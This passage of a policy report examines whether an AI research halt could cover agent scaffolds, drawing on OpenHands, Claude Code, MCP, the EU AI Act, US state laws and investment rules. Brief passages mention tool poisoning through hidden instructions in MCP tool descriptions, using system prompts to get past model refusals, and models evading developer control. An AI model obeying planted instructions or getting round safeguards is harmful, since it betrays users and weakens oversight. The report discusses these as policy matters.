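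| Lewis and colleagues' system | The question encoder and BART | Restricted if it counts as general-purpose AI | Restricted if the gain is large enough |
| Common pipeline | Nothing | Not restricted | Depends on the case: from 36 points better to 31 points worse than no retrieval |

RETRO closely fits the MIRI draft's clause on algorithms, since it is a new way of training a general language model that needs far fewer parameters. The 2020 system is a less clear case, because Lewis and colleagues call their method a "general-purpose fine-tuning recipe" but applied it to small models that answer questions, write quiz clues and check facts. Regulators would probably class a similar method for a leading model as restricted post-training research.

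The common pipeline easily passes the training test because building the index involves running an embedding model, not training one. Embedding all the documents in BrowseComp-Plus with an eight-billion-parameter model would take roughly 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about a thousandth of the amount at which the draft requires approval for training runs.

However, somebody had to train the embedding model, and the test's result for that work is uncertain. An embedding model only outputs lists of numbers, so its developer could argue that it isn't general-purpose AI. *CodeGrep* (2026) makes the boundary harder to draw because it trains a separate agent to find relevant code for a coding agent, whose own model stays the same. In an internal evaluation, the trained agent's results were very good in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for BM25. If a halt banned new training methods only for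 language models, it might prohibit CodeGrep but allow a better embedding model for the same coding agent.

Better search can also replace some training. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compared how well small models locate code with grep and with a semantic search tool. Before any training, models using the semantic tool scored 17.0 points higher at choosing the right files. After two rounds of training the models to search, the gap was 3.8 points, mostly because they had learned to search well with grep. During a halt, developers who couldn't train their models this way could recover part of the benefit by writing a better search tool. The evidence covers only small models and one narrow task, so it gives little idea of how much a leading model could gain.

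The effect test has a different problem with retrieval: the same code can give opposite results if a developer changes the documents, the question or the model. A regulator would have to decide which combination counts, since a pipeline that is harmless with one model may greatly improve the next.

### Search engines built for people

Another objection to the effect test is that it would cover work unrelated to AI models. BM25 is older than language models, and its developers wanted to help people find documents. If a web search company improved its rankings for human users, every agent that used the search engine would get better too. Under the test, the company's engineers would be doing capability research.

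Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from 2016, it named 4 per cent of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the 2018 copy, which volunteers had updated, it named 68 per cent correctly, with no further training.

A defender of the effect test could limit it to search tools made for agents. Chen and colleagues suggest designing retrievers around particular agents, since an agent is now the main reader of the results, and some researchers already do this. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) describes AgentIR, which combines each query with the agent's written reasoning before searching. *ITER* (2026) trains a retriever on records of agents' searches. These tools clearly serve agents, since human users don't supply a page of reasoning with each query.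 But both involve training a retriever, so a training test that included retrievers would cover them anyway.

The limited test would add mostly small changes to scaffolds, such as the tool that let GPT-4.1 open a whole document. People have always been able to do that by clicking on a search result. Treating the click as ordinary software and the tool call as capability research would be odd, but there is a practical difference. GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus for about 43 cents, and a company could run thousands of such agents at once, so the same improvement in a search engine might matter more when agents use it.

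A regulator could exempt search engines built for people and still restrict the tools that connect agents to them. But companies can use the same index for a website's search box and an agent's tool calls, so inspectors would need to know whether people or agents send the queries to tell which kind of work the index's developers were doing.

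## What is inside an open-source agent framework

Like a search index, much of the code in an agent framework is useful to people as well as to agents. A regulator could restrict only the code that serves the model if inspectors were able to find it. OpenHands is a good framework to check because anyone can read its source. Its developers first built a coding agent and now publish the agent's core as a library for building other agents. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, and *Harness Engineering* covers a version from July 2026.

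### OpenHands by function

The table lists ten jobs that OpenHands does. For each job, it shows a kind of ordinary software that does the same thing without a model, and any remaining part that only a model needs.

| Function | What OpenHands does | Ordinary counterpart | Part with no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loop | Calls the model, runs the tool calls in its reply, and repeats | Job schedulers | Rules that detect a stuck model, such as one that keeps talking without acting |
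| Tool descriptions | Defines each tool's inputs and rejects malformed ones | Web forms, programming interfaces | The text that explains to the model when to use the tool |
| Command execution | Runs commands on the user's machine or a server | Remote login, build servers | None |
| Isolation | Optionally runs the agent in a sealed container | Web hosting | None |
| Permissions | Rates the risk of each tool call and pauses for approval if it is high | Administrator password prompts | The model rates its own call |
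| Retries | Recovers from failed calls and can switch to another model | Payment systems, web browsers | Shortening the history when it is too long for the model |
| Session storage | Adds every event to a log and rebuilds the session from it after a crash | Database transaction logs | None |
| Shortening of context | Replaces old events with a summary | Programs that compress or delete old log files | A model writes the summary for another model to read |
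| Prompts | Joins 18 fixed sections and a changing block into one text | Mail merge | The wording |
| Logging | Sends each event to the user's screen and to monitoring tools | Monitoring of any web service | None |

Command execution, isolation, session storage and logging have complete counterparts in ordinary software. For isolation, OpenHands uses Docker, the same container software that web companies use. In the other six functions, only a small part is specific to models, and most of that part is text or rules of thumb about how models go wrong.

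A single tool call passes through most of these functions. OpenHands first checks the call against the tool's declared inputs. In the built-in setup, the call includes a field where the model rates its risk as low, medium, high or unknown. If the rating is high, the loop stops until the user approves or rejects the command. If the command needs a password, OpenHands supplies it only when the command runs and masks it in the output. It then saves the result to the log, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The risk rating is the only step that a build server would not also need, and a programmer can replace it with fixed rules.

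One result from the redesign of OpenHands suggests that model-specific code may be harder to separate from the rest of a framework than this evidence implies. Wang and colleagues ran the old and new versions on SWE-bench Verified with the same models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.0 per cent of the tasks in both, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 64.6 to 72.8 per cent, or 41 more of the 500 tasks. They attribute the gain to extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it acts. The new event log could easily store that reasoning, but the old design would have needed a lot of extra work to support it. The comparison has no run of the new version with extended thinking switched off, so the explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a tidier way of storing sessions, which is routine work for a database programmer, raised Sonnet 4.5's score by eight points and left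 Sonnet 4's unchanged.

Codex has the same functions in a much larger codebase of about 1.1 million lines. It adds written policies on which commands may run, a second model that reviews approval requests, and isolation built on the security features of three operating systems. But *Harness Engineering* finds that most of the code in large scaffolds has little to do with completing tasks. Hundreds of thousands of lines in Codex handle connections between its parts, plugins, a voice feature and the like. In OpenCode, an open-source rival, about three-fifths of the non-test code is for the terminal, web and desktop interfaces.

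### How much of Claude Code is specific to the model

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1.6 per cent of the code in Claude Code, a production scaffold, is decision logic. The rest handles such things as permissions, tools, context, storage and recovery from errors. Anthropic does not release Claude Code's source, but the study used a version that the company accidentally included in a routine update in March 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that "some internal source code" had leaked (Nolan, 2026).

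The 1.6 per cent figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. Liu and colleagues credit it to "community analysis" without naming anyone or explaining the method, and they place claims of that kind in the weakest of their three tiers of evidence. The total line count is also in doubt. They count about 512,000 lines, while *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) counts about 163,000 for the same release, so 1.6 per cent could be about 8,200 lines or about 2,600.

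File sizes allow a rough check of the 1.6 per cent figure. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), a blog post, puts the file with the main loop at 1,729 lines, and Liu and colleagues list it at 68 kilobytes, or about 40 characters a line. At that ratio, adding the file that manages conversations (47 kilobytes) and the one that defines what a tool is (30 kilobytes) gives roughly 3,700 lines. That is 0.7 per cent of the larger total and 2.3 per cent of the smaller one, so 1.6 per cent is at least in the right range. Entelligence's *Inside Claude Code* gives the tool file "roughly 29,000 lines", but at 30 kilobytes that would leave one character per line, so the figure is probably the file's size in bytes.

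The larger problem is that decision logic and model-specific code are different things. Claude Code's main loop closely resembles an ordinary job scheduler, while several parts with no ordinary counterpart fall in the 98.4 per cent. One is a trained classifier that judges whether an action is safe enough to run without asking the user. Another is the five-stage process that shortens the context. The first stage is an ordinary size limit that replaces very long tool results with a reference to the stored text. The last has a model summarise the whole conversation, and it runs only if the history is still too long after the other four. A regulator trying to measure how much of Claude Code exists only because of the model would have to go through it function by function, and nobody seems to have published such a count.

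Even a good count would be weak evidence of capability, since mini-SWE-agent covers nearly all the same functions in about 100 lines and solves most of SWE-bench Verified. The estimate mainly shows how much code a ban on "scaffold research" would cover if it made no exceptions.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many of an agent's tools run in separate programs, which the scaffold reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for listing and calling the tools a program offers. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The fund's board handles money and membership, and the protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions.

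When a scaffold connects to an MCP server (the program that offers the tools), it requests a list of them, and the server returns each tool's name, description, and input format. The scaffold passes these to the model along with its own tools. If the model then calls a tool to look up the patients on a hospital ward, the scaffold sends the server a message with four fields.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
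|---|---|---|
| jsonrpc | "2.0" | States the version of the message format |
| id | 7 | Lets the scaffold match the reply to the request |
| method | "tools/call" | Names the operation |
| params | name: "find_patients", arguments: ward "4B" | Gives the tool and its inputs |

The reply repeats the number 7 and contains the result, usually as text, with a mark if something went wrong.

Nothing in this message is specific to AI. The format is JSON-RPC, which programmers had used for years to let one program call a function in another. MCP most closely resembles the Language Server Protocol, which Microsoft published in 2016 and which MCP's specification cites as an inspiration. That protocol lets any code editor query a separate program to find where a function is defined or what is wrong with a line, so editor makers don't have to write support for every programming language. MCP saves the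 same kind of work. Connecting ten scaffolds to 100 services could take 1,000 connectors without a shared protocol, but takes ten clients and 100 servers with one.

With MCP, unlike earlier protocols, a model decides whether and how to use a tool partly by reading its description. A code editor, by contrast, doesn't behave differently because a language server is well documented. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning. Liu and colleagues cite a survey that found thousands of community-made MCP servers across 26 directories and sorted the threats from them into 16 scenarios.

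Eight of the eleven systems in *Harness Engineering* support MCP, including all four from model developers. OpenHands converts an MCP tool's input format into its own tool type, so the agent can use it like any built-in tool. The framework company wanted to connect its customers' agents to any database, and much of the general code for doing so is therefore already a public standard. Restricting that code would mean restricting a standard that a foundation maintains for the whole industry. The protocol also does not improve a model's score until someone connects it to a useful tool.

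### Who writes and reuses the code

LangChain, one of the best-known agent frameworks, is an open-source library of ready-made parts for connecting models to tools and data. The company behind it also helped to popularise the idea that an agent is a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* searched roughly four million lines of code from eleven leading agents and found that none ran on LangChain or on any of more than a dozen similar libraries. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, doesn't use either of Google's own frameworks. Developers wrote their own loops instead, and Anthropic also warns against general-purpose frameworks in its published advice on building agents. LangChain responded by building its own scaffold, Deep Agents.

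The eleven systems do share code at a lower level. OpenHands, Aider and mini-SWE-agent all use LiteLLM, a library that translates requests into the formats of more than 100 model providers, and OpenCode uses a similar library from the web company Vercel. Both libraries work roughly like database drivers. A rule aimed at agent frameworks would therefore miss the leading coding agents, while a rule on shared components would mostly cover translation code.

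OpenHands gives a better idea of who contributes. By late 2025, after 18 months, it had hundreds of contributors and more than 64,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code. A star is more like a bookmark than a record of use. Academics added many benchmarks to OpenHands. According to Wang and colleagues, this made the agent more general but brought in so much extra software that the product became heavy and fragile. Newer projects have gained stars faster. In July 2026 OpenCode had about 184,000, and Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research, had about 212,000 within five months of its release.

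Some scaffolds now depend on other scaffolds. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own agent, and Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June 2026, provides one interface to eleven scaffolds. Codex has copied Claude Code's names for the points where users can insert their own checks, and can import Claude Code sessions. Under an effect test, an improvement to Claude Code could therefore also count as an improvement to products from other companies.

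### The case against separating the code

Capability research and other scaffold work use the same programming languages and often involve the same people, but this does little to show that a ban could not separate them. OpenHands is written in Python, Claude Code in TypeScript and Codex in Rust, all of which are common in ordinary software. Graham Neubig, who co-wrote the OpenHands paper, is both a computer science professor and a founder of the company that sells the product. Governments classify weapons laboratories' simulations even though those are also written in ordinary programming languages, and a ban could likewise ignore the language if inspectors can identify the work by what it does.

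The argument from general reuse is stronger. The OpenHands table supports it completely for four functions, and also supports it for most of the other six. A bank could use the OpenHands event log to record transfers, for example. A ban on improving such code would restrict work that has nothing to do with AI, but exempting the code would also allow the change that may have added eight points to Sonnet 4.5's score.

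It is also easy to rewrite a scaffold from scratch. *Harness Engineering* ends with a 90-line scaffold that follows ten of its 18 design recommendations, and argues that such a script differs from a production system mostly in safety, error recovery and cost control. A ban on the basic loop would be almost impossible to enforce. However, model developers' own scaffolds did better than mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. If that advantage came from careful tuning, anyone could copy the result once it was published, but someone would first have to pay for the test runs needed to find it.

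Public copies make it practically impossible to recall existing code. Developers copied the leaked Claude Code source to GitHub within hours, according to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). A community project called Claw Code then rebuilt its architecture in Python and Rust and gained about 100,000 stars within days. Google's new command-line agent is closed-source, but the code of its predecessor, Gemini CLI, remains under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. A government could still restrict future improvements.

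### The case for separating part of it

Prompts and tool descriptions are the obvious candidates for separation, because they have no counterpart in ordinary software and developers tune them to particular models. They are often easy to locate. Codex keeps its instructions for each OpenAI model in a data file and fetches newer versions from OpenAI's server. OpenCode has nine base prompts for different families of models. Hermes sends some warnings to GPT and Gemini models but never to Claude, and comments in its code record the failures that led to the warnings. Developers also experiment with the wording. Mistral's coding agent selects among prompt variants with an A/B testing service, and Anthropic tried numerical limits on the length of Claude Code's messages in internal versions only.

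But a rule on prompts would cover a lot of trivial text. Mistral's prompt forbids emoji and words such as "seamless". OpenCode tells some models to answer in fewer than four lines. Several prompts used to forbid agents from committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history) without permission. Between April and July 2026, Mistral reversed that rule and OpenAI dropped it from its newest prompts. These rules mostly concern manners and trust, and it would be strange to require a research agency's permission for them.

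Prompts may also be the wrong part to restrict. *Harness Engineering* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a system repeatedly rewrote an agent's scaffold using feedback from its runs. It started from an agent with only a command line and reached 71.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers tested the components separately, the gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code that runs between steps, while the new system prompt alone did not help. Anthropic, however, has reported gains on SWE-bench from rewriting tool descriptions.

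**Evaluation loops** are a more promising place to draw a line. In such a loop, a developer measures an agent on a benchmark, changes its scaffold, and measures again. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, gave this job to coding agents. Each run went as follows:

1. The coding agent received the code of a second agent, a description of its task, and a budget of eight full evaluations.
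2. It read records of earlier attempts to find out where the second agent went wrong.
3. It changed the prompt, the tools, the control flow or the settings, and the system saved each edit automatically.
4. It spent one evaluation on the new version, then continued editing or went back to an older version.
5. At the end, the system chose the version with the best validation score and ran it on a hidden test set.

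Across 105 runs, the best setups improved scores by an average of about 8 to 9 per cent on three tool-use benchmarks, but by almost nothing on two tests of reasoning in science and mathematics. The coding agents nearly always edited the prompt first. Improvements often did not carry over when the second agent's model changed, though that would matter less during a halt.

This activity is easier to recognise than a type of code because it leaves a record of scores and edits. It also costs money, though not much. A full benchmark evaluation of OpenHands costs $100 to $1,000, so eight would cost $800 to $8,000.

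Careful companies also run evaluation loops for ordinary reasons. Thoughtworks advises clients to assemble 20 or 30 real jobs, score the agent on them, and repeat the test after every meaningful change. In a LangChain survey of 1,340 people that Liu and colleagues cite, 52.4 per cent reported evaluating their agents offline, on test cases instead of live users. A ban on evaluation loops would cover about half of these teams, including any hospital supplier that tests whether its connector returns the right patient.

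A narrower rule could restrict tuning on general benchmarks and allow tests on a company's own jobs. This would be practical to inspect in OpenHands, whose developers moved their benchmark code into a separate repository. They run the benchmarks only on demand, while cheap automatic tests run on every change, so an inspector could find the expensive runs without reading the rest of the code. The rule fails because the same runs also check that a change hasn't broken anything. In the comparison of the old and new versions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same in both, so the run served as a check of this kind, but Sonnet 4.5 showed a capability gain. The developers could not have known in advance which result they would get.

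**Work inside a laboratory's research programme** is the remaining candidate. Whether it counts as capability research or ordinary engineering depends on who does it and what they do with the results. Guo and colleagues expect the model and the scaffold to change together increasingly, with records of the agent's work showing what to improve in each. In a laboratory that works this way, a scaffold experiment also produces training data, and its purpose is easier to establish than that of a stranger's pull request.

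A rule that covered only laboratories would leave out OpenHands, along with whatever it gained from its redesign. It would cover the people with the most models, test runs and usage records to learn from, including their work that isn't in the public code. OpenAI can change Codex's prompts, reasoning levels and tool settings from its own server when it releases a model, without publishing a new version of the program. Inspectors would miss these changes if they read only the public repository, but inside the company they could ask for the test results behind them.

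## How current AI law treats code added to a model

European law already distinguishes the companies that make AI models from the people who build software around them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for AI products in the EU market. Its aims include improving that market and promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) repeats them in its opening pages. Article 2 of the Act exempts most research, testing and development that happens before a product reaches the market.

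### Models and systems in the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different products. Under a rough test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. The Act's preamble explains that a model is not a system on its own and becomes one when someone adds components such as a user interface.

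A scaffold is a component of this kind. In the Act's terms, Claude Opus 4.5 is a model, and Claude Code running Opus 4.5 is a system. The model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must document the model and give information to companies that build it into their systems. If the model is among the most advanced, the provider must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include loss of control over the model.

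The AI Act's duties depend mostly on what people use a system for. A coding assistant has few, while software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is on the Act's high-risk list and has many. The MIRI draft does almost the reverse, because it exempts specific applications. If a hospital used the framework company's connector in its triage software, the AI Act would regulate that software heavily and the draft would exempt it.

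Developers of open-source scaffolds have even fewer duties. Makers of components for high-risk systems normally have to give the system's provider technical help under a written agreement, but Article 25 exempts those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. OpenHands could therefore publish its event log without taking on duties for the systems that others build with it. This exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a separate one, which frees open-source models from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Act's preamble withholds the open-source exceptions from components that a developer charges for, which could affect the company that sells OpenHands.

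### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS, limit this to modifications that bring "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines then replace this test with a compute threshold, which is easier to check. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

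Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other. A modifier who exceeds the threshold is responsible only for the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that the threshold applies only to outsiders. The original developer's later changes count as part of the same model.

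For a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

| Change | Training compute used (FLOP) | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file-editing tool in the scaffold | 0 | 0% | No |
| Post-training on the framework's logs | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1% | No |
| Largest post-training run the MIRI draft would allow | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10% | No |
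| Much longer further training | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 40% | Yes |

A scaffold scores zero under this criterion, however much it improves the agent. The criterion also exempts nearly all the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey of post-training enhancements, which used far less compute than the threshold. It would be far too lenient for a research ban, because it would allow most of the work that even the training test restricts.

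Because the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion", the Commission might argue that a scaffold with a large enough effect brings a significant change in capabilities. That argument is weak because a scaffold is hard to call a "modification": it leaves the weights unchanged, so its author has no modified model to provide. The Commission's reading isn't final either. In its consultation on the guidelines, it acknowledged that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation (European Commission, 2025).

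In one case, a scaffold author can become a model provider without training anything. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer outside the EU releases a model and explicitly excludes its use there, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. This applies regardless of the scaffold's quality, because someone has to answer for the model in the EU market.

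### Why evaluators must use strong scaffolds

The AI Act does count scaffolds when measuring risk. Annex XIII includes the tools a model can access among the factors the Commission should consider when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, goes further. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

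Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do during a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The methods must also match what potential misusers could achieve and the setting in which the company expects people to use the model. The examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and the amount of computation at inference.

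So a company can't test a model only without a scaffold if it expects customers to run it as an agent. An evaluator who ran GPT-6 Astra only in ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, would badly underestimate it. A strong scaffold can be simple, though. METR's simple loop did as well as Claude Code when both ran Opus 4.5, so it would plausibly have met the requirement for that model.

Requiring strong scaffolds in tests is consistent with placing no model duties on the people who write them, because measuring a risk and choosing who must manage it are different problems. The danger depends on what anyone could do with the model, including strangers with good scaffolds, so the test has to include good scaffolds. The model's provider is the one company that every user depends on, and it can add safeguards or delay a release. A scaffold author controls one program among thousands, and users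 can replace it in an afternoon. A few providers are also much easier to supervise. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, the Code's chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

This arrangement has trouble with scaffolds that appear after the test. METR's (2025) example safety framework, based partly on the Code, addresses this by requiring the company to re-evaluate the model at set points during deployment and by adding safety margins. That works if the provider runs the model on its own servers, since it can tighten access after a bad result. If the provider has published the weights, it can't take them back, and only the scaffold developers, whom the Act does not cover, could still withhold the improvement.

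A halt agreement could borrow the evaluation rule more easily than the definition of a provider, for example in yearly tests of frozen models. But those tests need scaffolds, and a ban on scaffold research would prohibit work that the Code requires of evaluators unless it exempted them. A scaffold that an evaluator builds to find a dangerous ability is also just as useful to someone who wants to exploit it.

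### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the aim as gathering evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

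California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications" to the model. California therefore adds the compute used for a modification to the original total, whereas the EU compares the two. A model that took 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its main run and 10<sup>25</sup> in later training would pass the threshold, although neither run would alone. The MIRI draft could use a similar rule to stop developers from splitting a large run into smaller ones.

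Calling a scaffold a material modification wouldn't change much, because the law counts the computing used to make a modification, and writing a scaffold uses almost none. Even if California counted test runs, the framework company's 500-task test of its editing tool took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, so the company would have to repeat it a million times to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

Scaffolds matter more to the harms the law is meant to prevent. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, a catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention or evading its developer's control. A model could hardly do either without a scaffold. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also finds that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation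 may then be necessary. Better scaffolds are one way these models could come to pose that risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version closely follows California's law, with a few differences. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a "frontier developer" is a person who has *trained* a frontier model, which the law again defines by training compute. A company that has only built a scaffold around someone else's model is outside that definition, however capable its agent is.

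The amendment also changed New York's test for which large developers have extra duties from compute to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A revenue test makes sense for a transparency law, since a large company can afford the paperwork. It would not help much in a halt, because a small company's discovery could be as dangerous as a large one's.

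### American investment rules

The United States restricts some American investments in Chinese technology companies to keep American money from helping China's military, intelligence and surveillance services. The current rules took effect in January 2025. They regulate investors, so Chinese programmers don't break them by writing a scaffold. But to apply the rules, an investor has to know whether a company "develops" an AI system, and anyone enforcing a research ban would have to answer a similar question.

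The definition of an AI system in the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) has two parts. The first covers machine-based systems that use a model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The second covers any "software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that operates using such a system, which clearly includes an agent scaffold. Under a note in the rule, however, most scaffold authors do not count as developing this second kind of software, because a company must design or substantively modify the underlying model to do so. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the example of removing a third-party model's safeguards.

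This is the clearest statement of something like the training test in any of these laws. The safeguards example describes a result but not how the company achieves it. A company that used a system prompt to get around a model's refusals would change no weights, and the rules don't make clear whether that counts as modifying the model.

The rules also add up the training compute of every model in a combined system. If a Chinese company copied Land's ARC-AGI-2 scaffold, which uses models from three developers, the total would almost certainly exceed the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which investment becomes illegal. But under the note the total would not matter, because the company would not have designed or modified any of the models.

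In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury proposed to replace this approach with its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which would implement a law that Congress passed in 2025. The public has until 7 December to comment. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the changes to the AI rules.

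| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is a scaffold an AI system? | Yes, as software that uses one | Yes, and the definition names agent harnesses |
| Who develops an AI system? | A company that designs or substantively modifies the model | Also a company that "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model |
| Compute thresholds | Notice above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, ban above 10<sup>25</sup> (10<sup>24</sup> for mainly biological data) | None |
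| Intended uses | Ban for military, intelligence and mass surveillance; notice for some others, such as cybersecurity | No longer relevant |
| Main exemption | Adapting another company's model for internal, non-commercial use, except for certain sensitive uses | Internal, non-commercial use of another company's system |

Akin, another law firm, reads the proposal's treatment of scaffolds the same way in *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). If the framework company were Chinese, the current rules would let Americans invest in it as long as it only wrote scaffold code. Under the proposed rules, either the editing tool or the summariser would trigger a ban on the investment. The hospital connector probably would too, because it extends what the model can do and the proposal has no exemption for specific applications.

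The Treasury's explanation supports part of the case for an effect test. According to the National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*, the Treasury no longer thinks any single threshold can identify advanced models, because developers also raise capability through methods such as synthetic data and new post-training techniques. Both examples are training methods, so they are a better argument against compute thresholds than for including scaffolds.

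The proposal avoids the hardest part of an effect test, which is measuring the gain, because it covers any product that enhances the model at all. That is tolerable for an investment rule because a mistake means an American investor loses one deal, and the Chinese company can carry on with its work. In a research ban, the same wording would stop nearly everyone who sells software built on a model. Exempting specific applications would bring back the problem of deciding which code is general.

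The investment rules also classify whole companies, so the Treasury doesn't have to judge a particular change to a summariser. A research agency could similarly name the companies whose scaffold work it would review. That would be simpler than reviewing every change, but the agency would have to keep adding companies, and an open-source project with hundreds of unpaid contributors has no obvious company to name.

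## Two older legal lines through software: research tax relief and encryption export rules

Many governments reduce taxes for companies that do research and development, so tax officials have to decide which individual software projects count as research. The American investment rules avoid judging individual projects. American export rules on encryption are another precedent. In the 1990s the government applied them to programs that contained no encryption but had a place to plug it in.

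### Which software work is research

Most rich countries follow a manual from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, when they compile official R&D statistics. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) counts a software project as R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. The manual gives examples of software work that qualifies and work that does not.

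| Research | Routine work |
|---|---|
| New operating systems or programming languages | Business software built with known methods and existing tools |
| Search engines based on original technology | Websites or software made with existing tools |
| More efficient algorithms based on new techniques | New user features in an existing program |
| Original encryption or security techniques | Standard methods of encryption |
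| Customisation that adds knowledge and significantly improves the base program | Other customisation for a particular use |

Encryption work can fall on either side of the line because the criterion is novelty. A company that adds standard encryption to an unprotected product may improve its security far more than a company that invents a new cipher, but only the second company is doing research. Under the effect test, only the improvement would matter.

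The UK's test is similar. HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), a page in the British tax authority's manual, reproduces the government's guidelines, which require a project to seek an advance in the overall knowledge or capability of a field, not only in the company's own knowledge. The project must also face an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field could not readily resolve. Failed projects count too. So does work to rediscover another company's trade secret, because the baseline is what is publicly available or readily deducible from it.

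HMRC's advice on software in *CIRD81960* comes close to describing scaffold work. One of its examples of a genuine uncertainty is extending a software framework beyond its original design when nobody has published how to do it and a professional couldn't readily work it out. Configuring existing software to a company's own requirements is unlikely to qualify for the relief. HMRC also warns that work which qualified in earlier years may no longer do so because solutions have become available.

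The US research credit, in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, has a four-part test. The costs must be research costs under the tax code, the company must be seeking information that is technological in nature, and the information must be for a new or improved product or process. At least 80 per cent of the research activities must also be part of a process of experimentation. Whether there is uncertainty depends on the information available to the company, and the regulations don't require the result to go beyond what skilled professionals already know. The American test is therefore broader than the British one. Software that a company develops for its own administration has to pass a stricter test, which would not normally apply to a framework sold to customers.

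### A dispute over an AI product

Get Onbord, a small British company, claimed tax relief for developing an AI system to check the customers of financial firms, which have to verify who their clients are and assess the risk of money laundering. According to Stewarts, a law firm, the system was supposed to run the checks without a person validating each step. The tax adviser Ross Martin points out that the project relied heavily on open-source software.

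HMRC refused the claim because it thought the project did not advance overall knowledge or capability. Get Onbord sent more information. Taxation's *Application satisfied tests for research and development* (2024) reports that HMRC called the work "impressive" but still refused the claim. HMRC's argument was essentially that the work, though difficult and skilful, could have been done by any competent professional.

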